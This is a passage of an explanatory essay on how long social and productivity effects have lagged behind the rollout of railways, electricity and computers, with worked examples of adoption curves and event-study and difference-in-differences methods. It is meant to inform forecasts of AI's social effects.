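# Time lags between infrastructure rollout and social change: railways, electricity, the internet and AI

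## What the lag is and why forecasters want to know it

Railways, electric grids and the internet each took decades to build. Changes in where people lived, how they organised politically and how they ran their households followed, some within a few years and some a generation later. The lag is the time between a specified point in a technology's spread and a specified point in one of its consequences. Researchers have estimated many of these lags for these three technologies, and forecasters would like to use the estimates to predict the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI).

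Take Denmark, whose first domestic railway line opened in 1847 between Copenhagen and Roskilde. Görges, Rove and colleagues (2025), in *Tracks to Modernity*, followed the network through 1,589 parishes and asked, among other things, whether it helped to spread two local institutions: folk high schools, which were boarding schools for popular education, and community houses, where villagers held lectures and meetings. In the first version of the paper Görges and colleagues averaged the railway's effect year by year and found next to none on either institution before the 1880s. Counted from 1847, that is a lag of more than thirty years. But only eight of the parishes had a line by 1850. Counted from a parish's own connection, the lag shrinks to about fifteen years for the density of community houses in the area and about twenty for folk high schools. Both counts describe the same history, and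 neither means much without its starting point. (The authors themselves treat the institutional results as suggestive, and as less certain than their findings on population.)

Forecasters use cases like this because many economists consider AI a general-purpose technology. The classic definition, from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (a 1992 working paper published in a journal in 1995), has three parts. Firms across most of the economy use the technology. It keeps improving for a long time, so its cost falls and its uses widen. It also prompts further inventions, because people who adopt it find products and ways of working that would have made no sense without it.

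Those further inventions are a large part of why consequences come late. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, gives the example of steam power. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam early were a small fraction of the economy. The steady improvement also complicates measurement, because the technology of year twenty differs from that of year one and it may not be obvious which version produced an effect.

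Scholars disagree on which technologies count as general-purpose. Most lists include steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine and information technology, and some run to more than two dozen entries. Railways do little besides move people and goods, so it is probably better to call steam the general-purpose technology and the railway one application of it. Railways still belong in the comparison because they reached particular places on known dates. Kishtainy thinks AI is likely to be a general-purpose technology in its own right.

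### From the track to the school

Støvring, a village in northern Jutland, illustrates the stages that a lag can span. It lay on the railway between Hobro and Aalborg, which opened in 1869. The *rollout* is the building of that line and others like it. *Access* began when people in Støvring could catch a train. *Adoption* is the share of people, farms or shops that actually used the railway. It differs from access because a villager could live beside the station for years and never travel. The *direct effect*, or first-order effect, is the change for the users themselves, mainly in the time and cost of a journey. After 1856 the trip from Copenhagen to Altona, near Hamburg, took 14 hours, whereas the steamboat to Kiel alone had taken 36.

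A *second-order effect* is a change that comes from people adjusting to the direct ones. Shops, workshops and a cooperative creamery grew up around Støvring's station. In 1885, sixteen years after the village gained railway access, a teacher, Kristian Østergård, and a local seed trader, Ludvig Mosbæk, founded a folk high school there. They had first considered another village, but Mosbæk argued for Støvring, partly for its station and partly for its buildings, which would suit a school. Görges and colleagues use the story to show how the railway could have had this influence. They sensibly don't offer it as proof, because we can't tell from one village with a station and a school what happened in villages that had neither.

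The distinction between first-order and second-order effects owes much to the American sociologist William F. Ogburn (1886–1959). According to *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), Ogburn separated the *use* of an invention, which starts when individuals adopt it, from its *effect*, which comes later and appears in organisations and shared habits. One motorist on a city street has no particular social effect, but tens of thousands meeting at the same crossroads do. On this view, some delay is almost inevitable, because enough people have to use an invention before it has a social effect.

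Ogburn also thought of effects as a chain. In the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, an appreciation from 1959, the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan described how Ogburn followed an invention from new habits to the changes those habits brought, with less influence at each step. Ogburn enjoyed speculating about a link between the tin can and the falling birth rate. If he was right that influence weakens along the chain, remote consequences will be small, have many other causes, and take more years of data to detect. Any long measured lag may therefore include the time it takes to detect a change as well as the time the change took to happen.

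### Ogburn's cultural lag

Ogburn gave the lag its best-known name, *cultural lag*, in a 1922 book on social change. He divided culture into a material part (tools, machines, buildings, goods) and a non-material part. The non-material part includes what he called adaptive culture, the laws, customs and institutions through which people manage material things. He claimed that in modern times most changes begin in the material part and adaptive culture changes later. Until it catches up, society is badly adjusted to its material culture.

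Ogburn's most careful example of a lag was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. In the age of handicrafts, accidents were few, and suing a negligent employer was a tolerable remedy for an injured worker. Factories and railways multiplied accidents, while the courts let employers escape liability by arguing that the worker had accepted the risk or been careless, or that a fellow worker was to blame. Ogburn wanted to date when the old remedy stopped being adequate. He had no accident statistics for 1870, so he estimated 3,500 deaths that year by applying a later death rate of about one per thousand to the roughly 3.5 million men then in manufacturing, transport and trade. Using that estimate and figures for coal, iron, railway mileage and city populations, he placed the change in material conditions between 1850 and 1870. Five states had compensation laws in force at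 the start of 1912 and forty had them by 1920, so he chose 1915 as the end point and concluded that the lag had lasted about half a century. He could not attribute it to a lack of ideas, since Germany had had such a scheme since 1884.

The weak point is the start date, because the year a state passed a law is on record, but 1870 is Ogburn's opinion about when the states *should* have passed one. C. Wright Mills, another sociologist, complained in 1959 that the notion presented value judgements as statements about a sequence of events. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a thesis on why the idea stayed popular for decades, records that critics had long objected to its subjectivity. Osborne's 2023 master's thesis, *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, goes further and rejects the hypothesis as unsound, partly for presuming that the parts of a culture fit together and that change is progress.

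Critics also charged that, in Ogburn's account, technology moves first and society merely catches up. He gave them grounds when he wrote that "what you do is likely to be determined by technology". Godin thinks the charge is too easy, because Ogburn set out to trace one factor among several and by the 1940s was describing technology's influence as a matter of probability. Ogburn had already allowed for exceptions in 1922, when he wrote that his order of events was not "a universal dictum" and that a change in religion, for example, could come first and alter what people ate or built.

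The Danish case, though, suggests that the critics had a point. Building a railway first required political agreement, because only the state could grant a concession. Jutland's cattle exporters wanted a line south to Hamburg, while the national liberals wanted routes that would serve trade with England, and the two sides compromised only in 1861. The schools had a separate origin in the movement inspired by the theologian N.F.S. Grundtvig, a religious revival with its own ideas about education. Danes founded most of the folk high schools and community houses towards the end of the century, when the bulk of the network already existed. The long delay after 1847 was therefore partly a wait for the movement to have something to spread, and it would be odd to call it a failure to adapt to the railways.

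A forecaster can measure the lag without accepting Ogburn's theory. They can ask how many years after connection the schools became more common in connected parishes than in unconnected ones, without assuming that anyone was behind or that society needed the schools as an adjustment. But they have to give up the idea that the technology alone sets the length of the lag.

### The argument from past lags to AI

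The idea behind most forecasts of this kind has four premises, which forecasters rarely spell out:

1. Researchers can measure the lags between past rollouts and their social consequences.
2. Those lags have common causes.
3. AI shares those causes.
4. Forecasters can put dates on AI's rollout.

If all four hold, we can use past lags to estimate when AI's social effects will arrive, but only as a range of years, with some reason to prefer one end of it.

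The argument fails in different ways depending on which premise is false. If the lags can be measured but have no common causes, the average of a fifteen-year lag for one outcome and a five-year lag for another predicts nothing about a new case. If the other premises hold but the starting date is uncertain, a forecaster knows roughly how long the wait should be but not when it began. That is a real possibility for AI, because many starting dates are defensible.

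No single cause explains every lag. Ogburn's list included habit, attachment to old customs, vested interests, reforms whose costs fall on people who do not benefit, and state legislatures that met only every second year. Causes like these lie in people and institutions, and they would slow the response to almost any technology, including AI. Others lie in the hardware, such as the years it takes to lay track, and may have no counterpart in AI. How well past lags predict the lag for AI depends on which kind of cause contributed more to the delay.

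Lags may also be getting shorter. Kishtainy reports that the productivity gains from information technology came much faster than those from early steam, and expects that AI's may come faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies. This doesn't show whether social effects have sped up in the same way. The following sections test each premise in turn, beginning with how researchers fix the dates and estimate a lag.

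### Why the length matters

Short and long lags call for different preparation. If an effect is likely within five years, officials need measures ready before a good study appears, because by then the change will have happened. If it is more likely to take thirty, they have time to study it first, and the greater danger is that they stop looking for it. Ogburn was optimistic in 1937, writing that the lag between an invention's first development and its full use was long enough "to permit time for study and planning".

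Forecasters also need to know the length of the lag to judge whether a quiet early period means no effect or a late one. AI's contribution to productivity was still modest when Kishtainy wrote in December 2025, and some people were already calling this a paradox, after Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In the Danish parishes, the first decade of data would not have been enough to tell a late effect from no effect. Ten years after a parish got its railway, the estimated effects on its chances of having a folk high school and of having a community house were both close to zero. Over the next thirty years the estimate for schools rose to about four percentage points, though the individual yearly figures are noisy, while the estimate for community houses never became distinguishable from zero.

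A known lag would help a forecaster judge how much to lower the probability of an effect that has not appeared yet. If the forecaster gives the effect probability *p* before looking at the data, and a share *q* of real effects of that kind would still be invisible this long after the rollout, then seeing no effect changes the probability to *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 50 percent, the probability falls only to about 47 percent if nine in ten real effects would still be invisible, but to about 9 percent if one in ten would be.

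Forecasters have to estimate *q* from the historical record, and it differs from one outcome to another. Population in the Danish parishes responded as soon as the railway came, so ten years without change would have been strong evidence against an effect on population, but almost no evidence against an effect on schools.

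## Choosing the dates between which a lag is measured

The lag for the Danish folk high schools depended on whether it was counted from the first railway line or from a parish's own connection. Other technologies have more possible start and end dates, and researchers don't always state which they used.

### Starting points

*Invention* is the earliest possible start for a lag, and historians can usually date it at least roughly. But hardly anyone can respond to a machine before it is sold, so a lag counted from invention includes the years engineers spent making the machine cheap and reliable. The *first commercial service* better marks when society could begin to respond. For electric power in the United States, that was 1882, when Thomas Edison began selling current in New York, although only a few customers near his power station could buy it.

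Researchers can also measure the lag from the year when a given share of people or places had *access*. This suits consequences that begin once the technology is available, such as families moving to a town because it has a station. Railway and power companies tended to record when they opened a line. The people along it often had little say in the date, which makes it easier to separate the technology's effect from the character of the place.

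Measuring a lag from the date when a given share of people are *users* suits effects that depend on use, such as those of Ogburn's motorists at the crossroads. But people choose whether to adopt, and early adopters are often richer or better educated than their neighbours, so an apparent early effect may be a difference that already existed. A given *intensity of use*, meaning how much each adopter uses the technology and for how many purposes, is probably closest to the cause of most social effects, but historians have the least data on it.

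Lags measured from a later starting point are shorter, and probably vary less from case to case, because they leave out more of the waiting. Later starting points are less useful for early forecasts, because the forecaster also has to predict when the starting point will occur.

### End points

The *onset lag* runs to the first year in which researchers can tell an effect from zero. It matters most to officials who need warning, but it depends on the data as well as the history. With ten times as many parishes, a researcher could detect a smaller effect and would report an earlier onset. The *half-effect lag* runs to the year when an effect reaches half its final size. A noisy year affects it less, but nobody can calculate it until they know the final size. Researchers can also measure to the *peak* of an effect that grows and then fades, or to the *stable level* of a lasting change, although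 other events usually intervene before anything settles.

The choice of dates depends partly on whether a study measures a level or a growth rate. Suppose a reorganisation raises output per worker by 30 percent over ten years and then has no further effect. It adds a little under three percentage points a year to growth during that decade. Someone studying growth will report a temporary effect, while someone studying the level will report a lasting one.

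Researchers with enough data can avoid choosing an end point by publishing the *lag profile*, the share of the final effect present after each year. For the older technologies, they often have too few observations to do this.

### Electric motors in American factories

The best-known lag of this kind comes from the economic historian Paul David. His 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* offered an explanation for why computers had not yet raised measured productivity by comparing them with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories took off only after the First World War. To explain the delay, David could draw on *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), in which the energy analyst Warren Devine used journals and debates from the engineering societies of the period to describe how factories switched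 to electric power in stages.

Until the late nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned *line shafts*, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so owners had to set the machines in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire plant.

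The first factory motors, from about 1883, simply replaced the steam engine. A visitor to a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 found motors in the basement next to the old engines, with one motor driving 1,200 looms through the existing shafts.

In the 1890s some firms adopted *group drive*, in which one motor turns a short shaft for a cluster of machines. General Electric's Schenectady plant used 43 motors for about a mile of shafting. A firm with group drive could shut down one department while the rest kept running, and it typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a large fuel saving reduced total costs very little.

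*Unit drive* gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It usually cost more to install, because the separate motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one group motor. But owners could arrange their machines in the order of the work, run cranes through space that belts had filled, put up lighter buildings because the roof no longer carried the shafting, and extend the plant without rehanging shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Manufacturers who reported to technical meetings were probably enthusiasts, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

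Engineers knew by 1901 roughly what unit drive could do, but it became the usual method only around the 1920s. Part of the delay was due to equipment. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to unit drive. Cheap electricity from utilities also came late. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent of it.

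The rest of the delay came from old factories that still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s mostly because owners could not profitably replace serviceable plants built for steam or water power. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, similarly found that established manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 had sunk money in older technology and could not take full advantage of electricity. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

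### Forty years or almost none

The surge itself was large. David and Wright put the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) in American manufacturing at less than one percent a year for about three decades, and at more than five percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Thirteen of the fourteen major industry groups accelerated, which fits a common cause better than a few lucky industries. With 1919 as the end point, the length of the lag depends on where the count begins:

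| Starting point | Date | Years to 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's carbon-filament lamp | 1879 | 40 |
| First sale of electric power | 1882 | 37 |
| First motor driving factory machinery | 1883 | 36 |
| Just under 5 percent of factory power electric | 1899 | 20 |
| 25 percent of factory power electric | 1909 | 10 |
| 50 percent of factory power electric | about 1918 | about 1 |

Almost all of the forty-year lag is the time factories took to get half their power from electric motors. The 50 percent threshold stands out only to someone who already knows when the surge came. Nobody in 1909 had a reason to choose it over 25 or 75 percent, so this case doesn't establish that effects arrive when a technology reaches half of its possible users.

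The 1919 date for the surge could be off by a couple of years, because David and Wright had no annual figures for total factor productivity and the war fell between the years they compared. The share of power is also a stand-in for what mattered, which was how many machines had their own motors. It includes both motors that turned old line shafts and motors that ran a single machine, and nobody at the time collected full figures on the second kind.

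David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and a largely separate change in the labour market. Relative to prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, partly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. If David and Wright are right, part of the forty-year lag was a wait for labour market changes that had little to do with electricity.

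Their comparison with Britain supports the same conclusion. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. As a latecomer, it could copy a finished technology without repeating the early mistakes. Its manufacturing productivity growth rose too, but only from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent in 1924–37. Britain therefore adopted electric power faster than the United States but gained less from it, so a lag measured in the United States, the pioneer, would have been a poor guide to what happened in Britain.

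Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) challenge David more directly in *Powering Up Productivity*. They studied large urban counties in the United States from 1890 to 1940, comparing industries that had needed a lot of power before electrification with industries that had needed little. By 1900, the productivity gap between the two had already grown faster within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, where electricity was cheaper, than in counties further away. By 1920, productivity in industries with high power needs had grown about 10 percent more, relative to those with low needs, near the plants than further away. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, the familiar long lag reappeared.

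They conclude that electricity's gains came slowly to the nation as a whole but very quickly to places with cheap power. They located the plants mainly from a 1912 map, so their dates for local access are rough, and they measured a gap between industries, not the growth of a whole local economy. Still, the reorganisation that Devine described appears in their data within about ten years, with more capital and a different mix of workers. This suggests that much of the national lag was a wait for cheap current to arrive, and that owners who had it adapted faster than David's account implies.

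### The adoption curve

If a large part of a lag is the wait for adoption, a forecaster needs some way to describe adoption. The usual tool is the logistic curve. It follows from one assumption, that the number of new adopters at any time is proportional both to the people who already have the technology and to the potential users who don't have it yet. Adoption then starts slowly, speeds up and levels off:

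*S(t)* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *S(t)* is the share of adopters in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *m* is the year it reaches half of *K*, and *r* is the growth rate. The equation is equivalent to ln(*S* / (*K* − *S*)) = *r*(*t* − *m*), a straight line in *t*, so two observations are enough to find *r* if *K* is known.

*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) reports that fewer than 10 percent of American farms had electricity in 1930 and that 95 percent had it in 1955. With 10 percent for 1930 and a ceiling of 100 percent, the left-hand side of the equation is ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 in 1930 and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in 1955. It rises by 5.14 in 25 years, so *r* is about 0.21 a year. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes 2 ln 9 / *r*, or about 21 years, and the curve passes 50 percent around the end of 1940.

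These calculations don't show that farms followed a logistic curve, because a logistic curve can be drawn through almost any two points. Farms probably followed one only loosely. Private companies avoided rural lines in the 1920s because they expected to lose money on them, and the federal agency that lent money to build them was created only in 1935.

Factory motors allow a fairer test because *Power in manufacturing*, by Atack and Bateman, gives horsepower for many years. By its figures, electric motors had 4.5 percent of factory power in 1899 and 25 percent in 1909. A forecaster in 1910 who fitted a logistic curve to those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, would have found a growth rate *r* of about 0.20. They would have expected half of factory power to be electric by 1914 or 1915 and 90 percent by about 1926. Factories passed the halfway mark in 1917 or 1918, about three years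 later than forecast, but they were still just short of 90 percent in 1939. The growth rate had dropped to about 0.13 after 1909, and the last users took far longer to convert than the early pace implied.

The farm figures also show why a country may need more than one starting date. By 1930, 85 percent of American nonfarm homes had electrical wiring, and electric motors supplied about four-fifths of factory power. A study of how electricity changed family life would have to start measuring the lag much later for a typical farm family than for a family in town.

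### Connected places and unconnected households

The ceiling *K* can be well below 100 percent, and a forecaster who assumes full adoption will expect effects that never arrive. In Rwanda, for example, a large government programme helped to raise the share of households with electricity from 6 percent in 2009 to 54 percent in 2023. In 2022, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues returned to 41 rural communities that had had the grid for up to ten years, and for eight to nine on average (*Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*). Only 51 percent of all households there were connected. Among households directly under the lines, which could connect for the lowest fee of 93 dollars, 82 percent were connected, a share that had hardly risen since 2015.

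Households that did connect used little power. They averaged 8.1 kilowatt-hours a month, about what a refrigerator uses in a week, and half used 4 or less. Nearly all had electric lamps and most charged a phone, but only 23 percent owned any appliance other than a lamp, phone or radio. Fewer than one in twenty used an appliance to earn money. In the utility's sales records, electricity purchases peaked in the first years after a household connected and then declined.

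Masselus and colleagues asked whether earlier studies, most of which looked two or three years after connection, had measured too early. For adoption and use, the answer seems to be no. A researcher who measured the lag from the date of access, found no economic change after ten years and attributed this to a long lag would be wrongly assuming that use was still growing in these communities. On American farms after 1930, use soon followed access, making social effects possible. This was at least partly because, as Lewis and Severnini note, even poor households could borrow to wire the house and buy appliances.

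### Productivity lags for computers

Estimates for computers also vary with the dates chosen. In a note of 1 July 2026, Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs looked at what happened after an industry's investment in information and communications technology rose by one percentage point of its capital stock, according to 赵's Chinese news report *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”*. Measured productivity growth was slightly lower for the first four years. A clear gain appeared around year eight and peaked around year twelve, at about 0.6 percentage points. If the lag is instead measured from the commercial launch of the personal computer in about 1981 to the national acceleration in productivity in the late 1990s, it is some fifteen years.

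A plausible cause of the early dip is that firms pay for equipment and reorganisation before they get anything back. Peng estimates that each dollar of hardware needed at least 1.70 dollars of other investment, about two-thirds of it in software and databases. This is one bank's estimate from industry data, so the order of magnitude is probably more reliable than the exact years.

David and Wright lined up computers and factory electrification by adoption instead of by date. Judging by computers' share of the services that firms got from their equipment, they placed the American economy of the late 1980s about where factory electrification had stood around 1900. If computers had followed the dynamo's timetable, the productivity surge would have come about twenty years later, in the late 2000s. It came in the second half of the 1990s, in roughly half the time. David and Wright had warned in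 1999 against using the analogy to forecast timing, because a technology's path depends on future private decisions and public policies.

### Checking a published lag

Anyone who wants to use a published lag, for AI or anything else, should first find out the following:

1. What event starts the count, and for whom. A national launch and one town's connection can be decades apart.
2. Whether that event is access, adoption or a certain intensity of use. If it is access, look for evidence that people went on to use the technology.
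3. Whether the lag ends at the first detectable effect, half of the effect, a peak or a stable level, and whether the study measured a level or a growth rate.
4. How often anyone collected the data. A lag that rests on a census every five or ten years is no more precise than that.
5. Whether the researcher picked the starting threshold after seeing when the effect arrived.
6. Whether the study compares a whole country over time or connected places with unconnected ones. Electricity in American factories gave a long lag on one comparison and a short one on the other.
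7. How long the starting point will take to arrive in the new case. If a lag runs from 50 percent adoption, the forecaster has to add the years until 50 percent, along with the error in that estimate.

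## Estimating a lag from a rollout that reached places at different times

If the national share of homes with electricity and some social outcome both follow steady trends, a forecaster cannot find the lag between them by sliding one series along until it fits the other, because a lag of five years fits as well as one of thirty. If adoption follows *x(t)* = *a* + *bt* and the outcome follows *y(t)* = *c* + *dt*, then *y(t)* is an exact linear function of *x(t − L)* for every *L*, because a longer delay changes only the constant.

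Real trends bend, so a researcher can try to match a bend in adoption to a later bend in the outcome. But a country usually has only one clear bend for each technology, and other things change around the same time. For example, the productivity surge in American factories followed both electrification and a sharp fall in immigration. The dispute over whether electric appliances helped cause the American baby boom began with matched national trends like these.

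A staggered rollout, which reaches different places in different years, makes it much easier for researchers to separate its effects from those of other events. Danish parishes got their railways over about half a century, so a war or a bad harvest in any one year hit some parishes that had had trains for a decade and others that had none.

### Difference-in-differences

The basic tool, *difference-in-differences*, compares one change with another. The outcome *Y* might be a town's population:

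effect = (change in *Y* in towns that got a railway) − (change in *Y* over the same years in towns that did not)

If towns with a new railway grew by 30 percent over a decade and towns without one grew by 20 percent, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed growth equally in all towns. It also removes permanent differences between towns, so it doesn't matter if the railway towns were bigger to begin with.

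The estimate is right only if the railway towns would have grown by the same 20 percent without the railway. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*, and nobody can check it directly, because those towns did get the railway. Researchers also have to assume that people did not start reacting before the line opened.

Berger and Enflo (2014), in *Locomotives of Local Growth*, applied the method to Swedish towns and estimated that those with an early railway grew 27 percent larger, relative to other towns, between 1855 and 1870. But this is a single figure for the whole period, and estimating the lag requires knowing how the effect built up over those fifteen years.

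### The event study

An *event study* gives a separate estimate for each year before and after connection. Without the refinements, the usual equation, as set out by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, is:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + Σₕ τₕ · 1[t − Eᵢ = h] + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the outcome in place *i* in year *t*, for example the logarithm of population, so that small effects read roughly as percentages.
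- αᵢ is a constant for each place. It absorbs permanent differences between places.
- βₜ is a constant for each year. It absorbs whatever happened everywhere in that year.
- Eᵢ is the year in which place *i* got its connection, so t − Eᵢ is the number of years since then, or *event time*.
- 1[t − Eᵢ = h] equals 1 when the place is exactly *h* years from its connection and 0 otherwise.
- τₕ is the effect *h* years after connection. The sum leaves out h = −1, so every τ is a difference from the year before connection.
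- εᵢₜ is everything else.

The estimates τ₀, τ₁, τ₂ and so on, divided by the final effect, make up the lag profile. The estimates for years before connection are a check, since a railway that doesn't exist yet should have no effect. If they climb towards the connection date, the places were probably already growing faster. Flat estimates don't rule this out, because noisy data can hide a moderate trend.

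Suppose the true effect of a railway on a town's population is zero for ten years, then rises by one point a year to 10 percent in year twenty, and stays there. The half-effect lag is fifteen years. The effect begins after year ten, but the measured onset comes only when the estimate is about two standard errors from zero, which is year eleven if the standard error is half a point and year eighteen if it is four points. A single significant year is weak evidence, because about one in twenty yearly estimates of a zero effect will look significant by chance, so waiting for several in a row is safer.

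Many researchers group together all the years after some cut-off, which assumes that the effect has stopped changing by then. In this example, a cut-off at year ten would average years before the effect began with years when it had reached its full size, hiding how it changed over time.

### When the control town is still changing

Slow effects cause a further problem when places connect at different dates. Keep the same effect and take three towns. Town A gets a railway in 1860, town B gets one in 1870, and town C never does. The true effect on population, in percent, is:

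| Town | Line opens | 1850 | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1860 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1870 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose too that every town would grow by 5 percent a decade without a railway. Between 1870 and 1880, B grows by 5 percent and A by 15. A researcher who uses A as the control for B gets 5 − 15 = −10 points, so the railway appears to have reduced B's growth by 10 points when it has had no effect there yet. C also grows by 5 percent, so using C as the control gives the correct estimate, zero. A is a bad control only while the effect of its own railway is still changing, so it would be a good one from 1880 to 1890.

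The standard regression, known as *two-way fixed effects*, uses A automatically, though hardly anyone would choose it on purpose. It keeps the constants for place and year but replaces all the τs with a single effect. Goodman-Bacon (2021) proved that the resulting estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods, including comparisons with places that already have the technology. The estimate is causal only if the effect stays constant over time, which a study of lags cannot assume.

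With only A and B and censuses from 1850 to 1880, the regression gives an effect of −3.3 percent, although the railway never harms either town. The true average effect over the five observations of a town with a railway is +2 percent. Adding C raises the estimate only to zero, because the regression gives zero weight to the only effect in the data, A's 10 percent in 1880.

Borusyak and colleagues showed that the regression tends to give low or negative weight to late observations of places that connected early, which capture the long-run effects. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), a paper about overdose deaths, makes the same point about laws that states adopted in different years. The regression therefore tends to understate effects that grow and overstate effects that fade. Borusyak and colleagues found an overstatement of this kind in research on how American households spent their tax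 rebates. An earlier analysis had in effect put heavy weight on the first week after the payment and negative weight on some later weeks. Their estimates of spending over the first quarter are about half as large, and nearly all of the response came within a month.

The results in Hull (2026), *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences*, are somewhat reassuring. Hull re-estimated 1,430 published results from 116 economics papers with the old regression and with newer methods, using AI agents for most of the replication work. The sign changed in 12 to 15 percent of the comparisons, but the gap between the two estimates was also statistically significant in only 3 to 4 percent. The newer methods were less precise, with standard errors 9 or 40 percent larger on average, depending on the method.

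This mostly settles whether an average effect is likely to have the wrong sign. It helps less with timing, because Hull averaged each event study over all the years after the event. Sign reversals were more common where a larger share of places already had the treatment when the data began, and records of old infrastructure often begin after the first lines were built.

### The Callaway and Sant'Anna remedy

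The most widely used remedy comes from Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, a working paper published in a journal in 2021. Their method never uses a place that already has the technology as a control. It has three steps:

1. Group the places by the year *g* in which they connected.
2. For each group and each later year *t*, take the group's average change in *Y* since year *g* − 1 and subtract the average change over the same years among places still unconnected in *t*. Call the result ATT(*g*, *t*), the average effect on that group in that year.
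3. To get the effect *e* years after connection, average ATT(*g*, *g* + *e*) over all groups that the data follow for at least *e* years, weighting each group by its size.

The second step is to predict what would have happened without the railway. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes this as taking the place's own outcome just before connection and adding the average change among the controls. Borusyak and colleagues make the prediction slightly differently, by fitting the place and year constants to all the unconnected observations at once.

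The controls can be places that never connect or places that have not connected yet. Places that never got a railway may be too remote or too poor to be a fair comparison. Places that got one later are often more alike, and Görges and colleagues used only these as controls for their Danish parishes. The choice of controls can change whether a study finds an effect. In their data, the old regression showed that a railway made a parish more likely to have a community house, but the Callaway and Sant'Anna method showed no significant effect.

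These controls run out once every place has connected. Borusyak and colleagues proved that if every place eventually connects, researchers cannot estimate effects at lags equal to or longer than the gap between the first and last connections without further assumptions. In the example, A and B connected ten years apart and the whole effect arrives after year ten, so no method could estimate it from those two towns without such assumptions. To see the full effect in year twenty, a researcher needs a comparable town that went without a railway for more than twenty years after A got one.

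A fast rollout limits how long a lag can be measured. Most American farms got electricity within a single generation, after which few farms without power were left for comparison. This method would therefore miss a social effect of electricity that took forty years to appear.

The third step can also mislead, because the groups in the average change with event time. Görges and colleagues found little or no population gain in parishes that got a line before 1860 and clear gains in those connected later. Only the early parishes have forty years of data after connection, so a pooled profile could appear to fade over the decades even if no parish lost what it had gained. Callaway and Sant'Anna address this by *balancing* the profile, which means using only the groups with data for the whole span. This leaves fewer places and widens the error margins.

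Anyone reading an onset from a published plot should also check the software settings. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, simulated a treatment with no effect in places that were already growing faster than the controls. The traditional event study gave a straight line through the treatment date, so a reader could see that the growth had started earlier. With the same data, the default settings of one package for the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator gave a line that was flat up to that date and rose after it, which looks just like an effect that starts immediately.

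The kink appears because the software compares each year before treatment with the year just before it, but compares every later year with the last year before treatment. Choosing a "universal" base period makes the estimates before and after treatment comparable. Roth found that another popular package, based on the method of Borusyak and colleagues, produced a sudden drop at the treatment date instead.

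### Event time and calendar time

The calendar year always equals the connection year plus the event time (the number of years since connection), so researchers cannot separate some explanations. Borusyak and colleagues illustrate the problem with two places that connect in different years and whose outcomes rise along parallel straight lines. Two explanations fit these data equally well. Either the technology did nothing and both places were growing anyway, or there was no general growth and the technology caused all of the rise, including the part before it arrived, because people expected it.

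If an event study includes no never-connected places, adding any straight line to the whole profile fits the data equally well. Software may then drop a term arbitrarily, which gives the profile a meaningless slope. Researchers can solve this by including never-connected places or, if the history supports it, by assuming that the profile is flat before connection.

The measured lag can also depend on when each town was connected. Suppose a movement reaches the whole country in 1880 and takes hold at once wherever there is a station. Towns connected in 1850 will show a lag of thirty years, and towns connected in 1870 a lag of ten. An event study will give an estimate in between, which will depend mainly on how many towns got their lines in each year, so it would not help predict the lag for the next technology.

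Researchers can test for this by estimating the effect separately for each connection group, as Callaway and Sant'Anna's method already does. If the effect arrives after the same number of years in every group, the lag probably belongs to the technology. If it arrives in the same calendar year, it probably depended on something else. The Danish schools seem to have arrived late at least partly because they depended on the movement behind them.

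### Planned routes and early reactions

Planners may send railways to towns that are already growing, and a researcher will then credit the railway with growth that would have happened anyway. They may also favour struggling regions, which makes the estimated effect too low. The usual solution is an *instrument*, something that changed a town's chance of getting a line but had no other influence on its growth.

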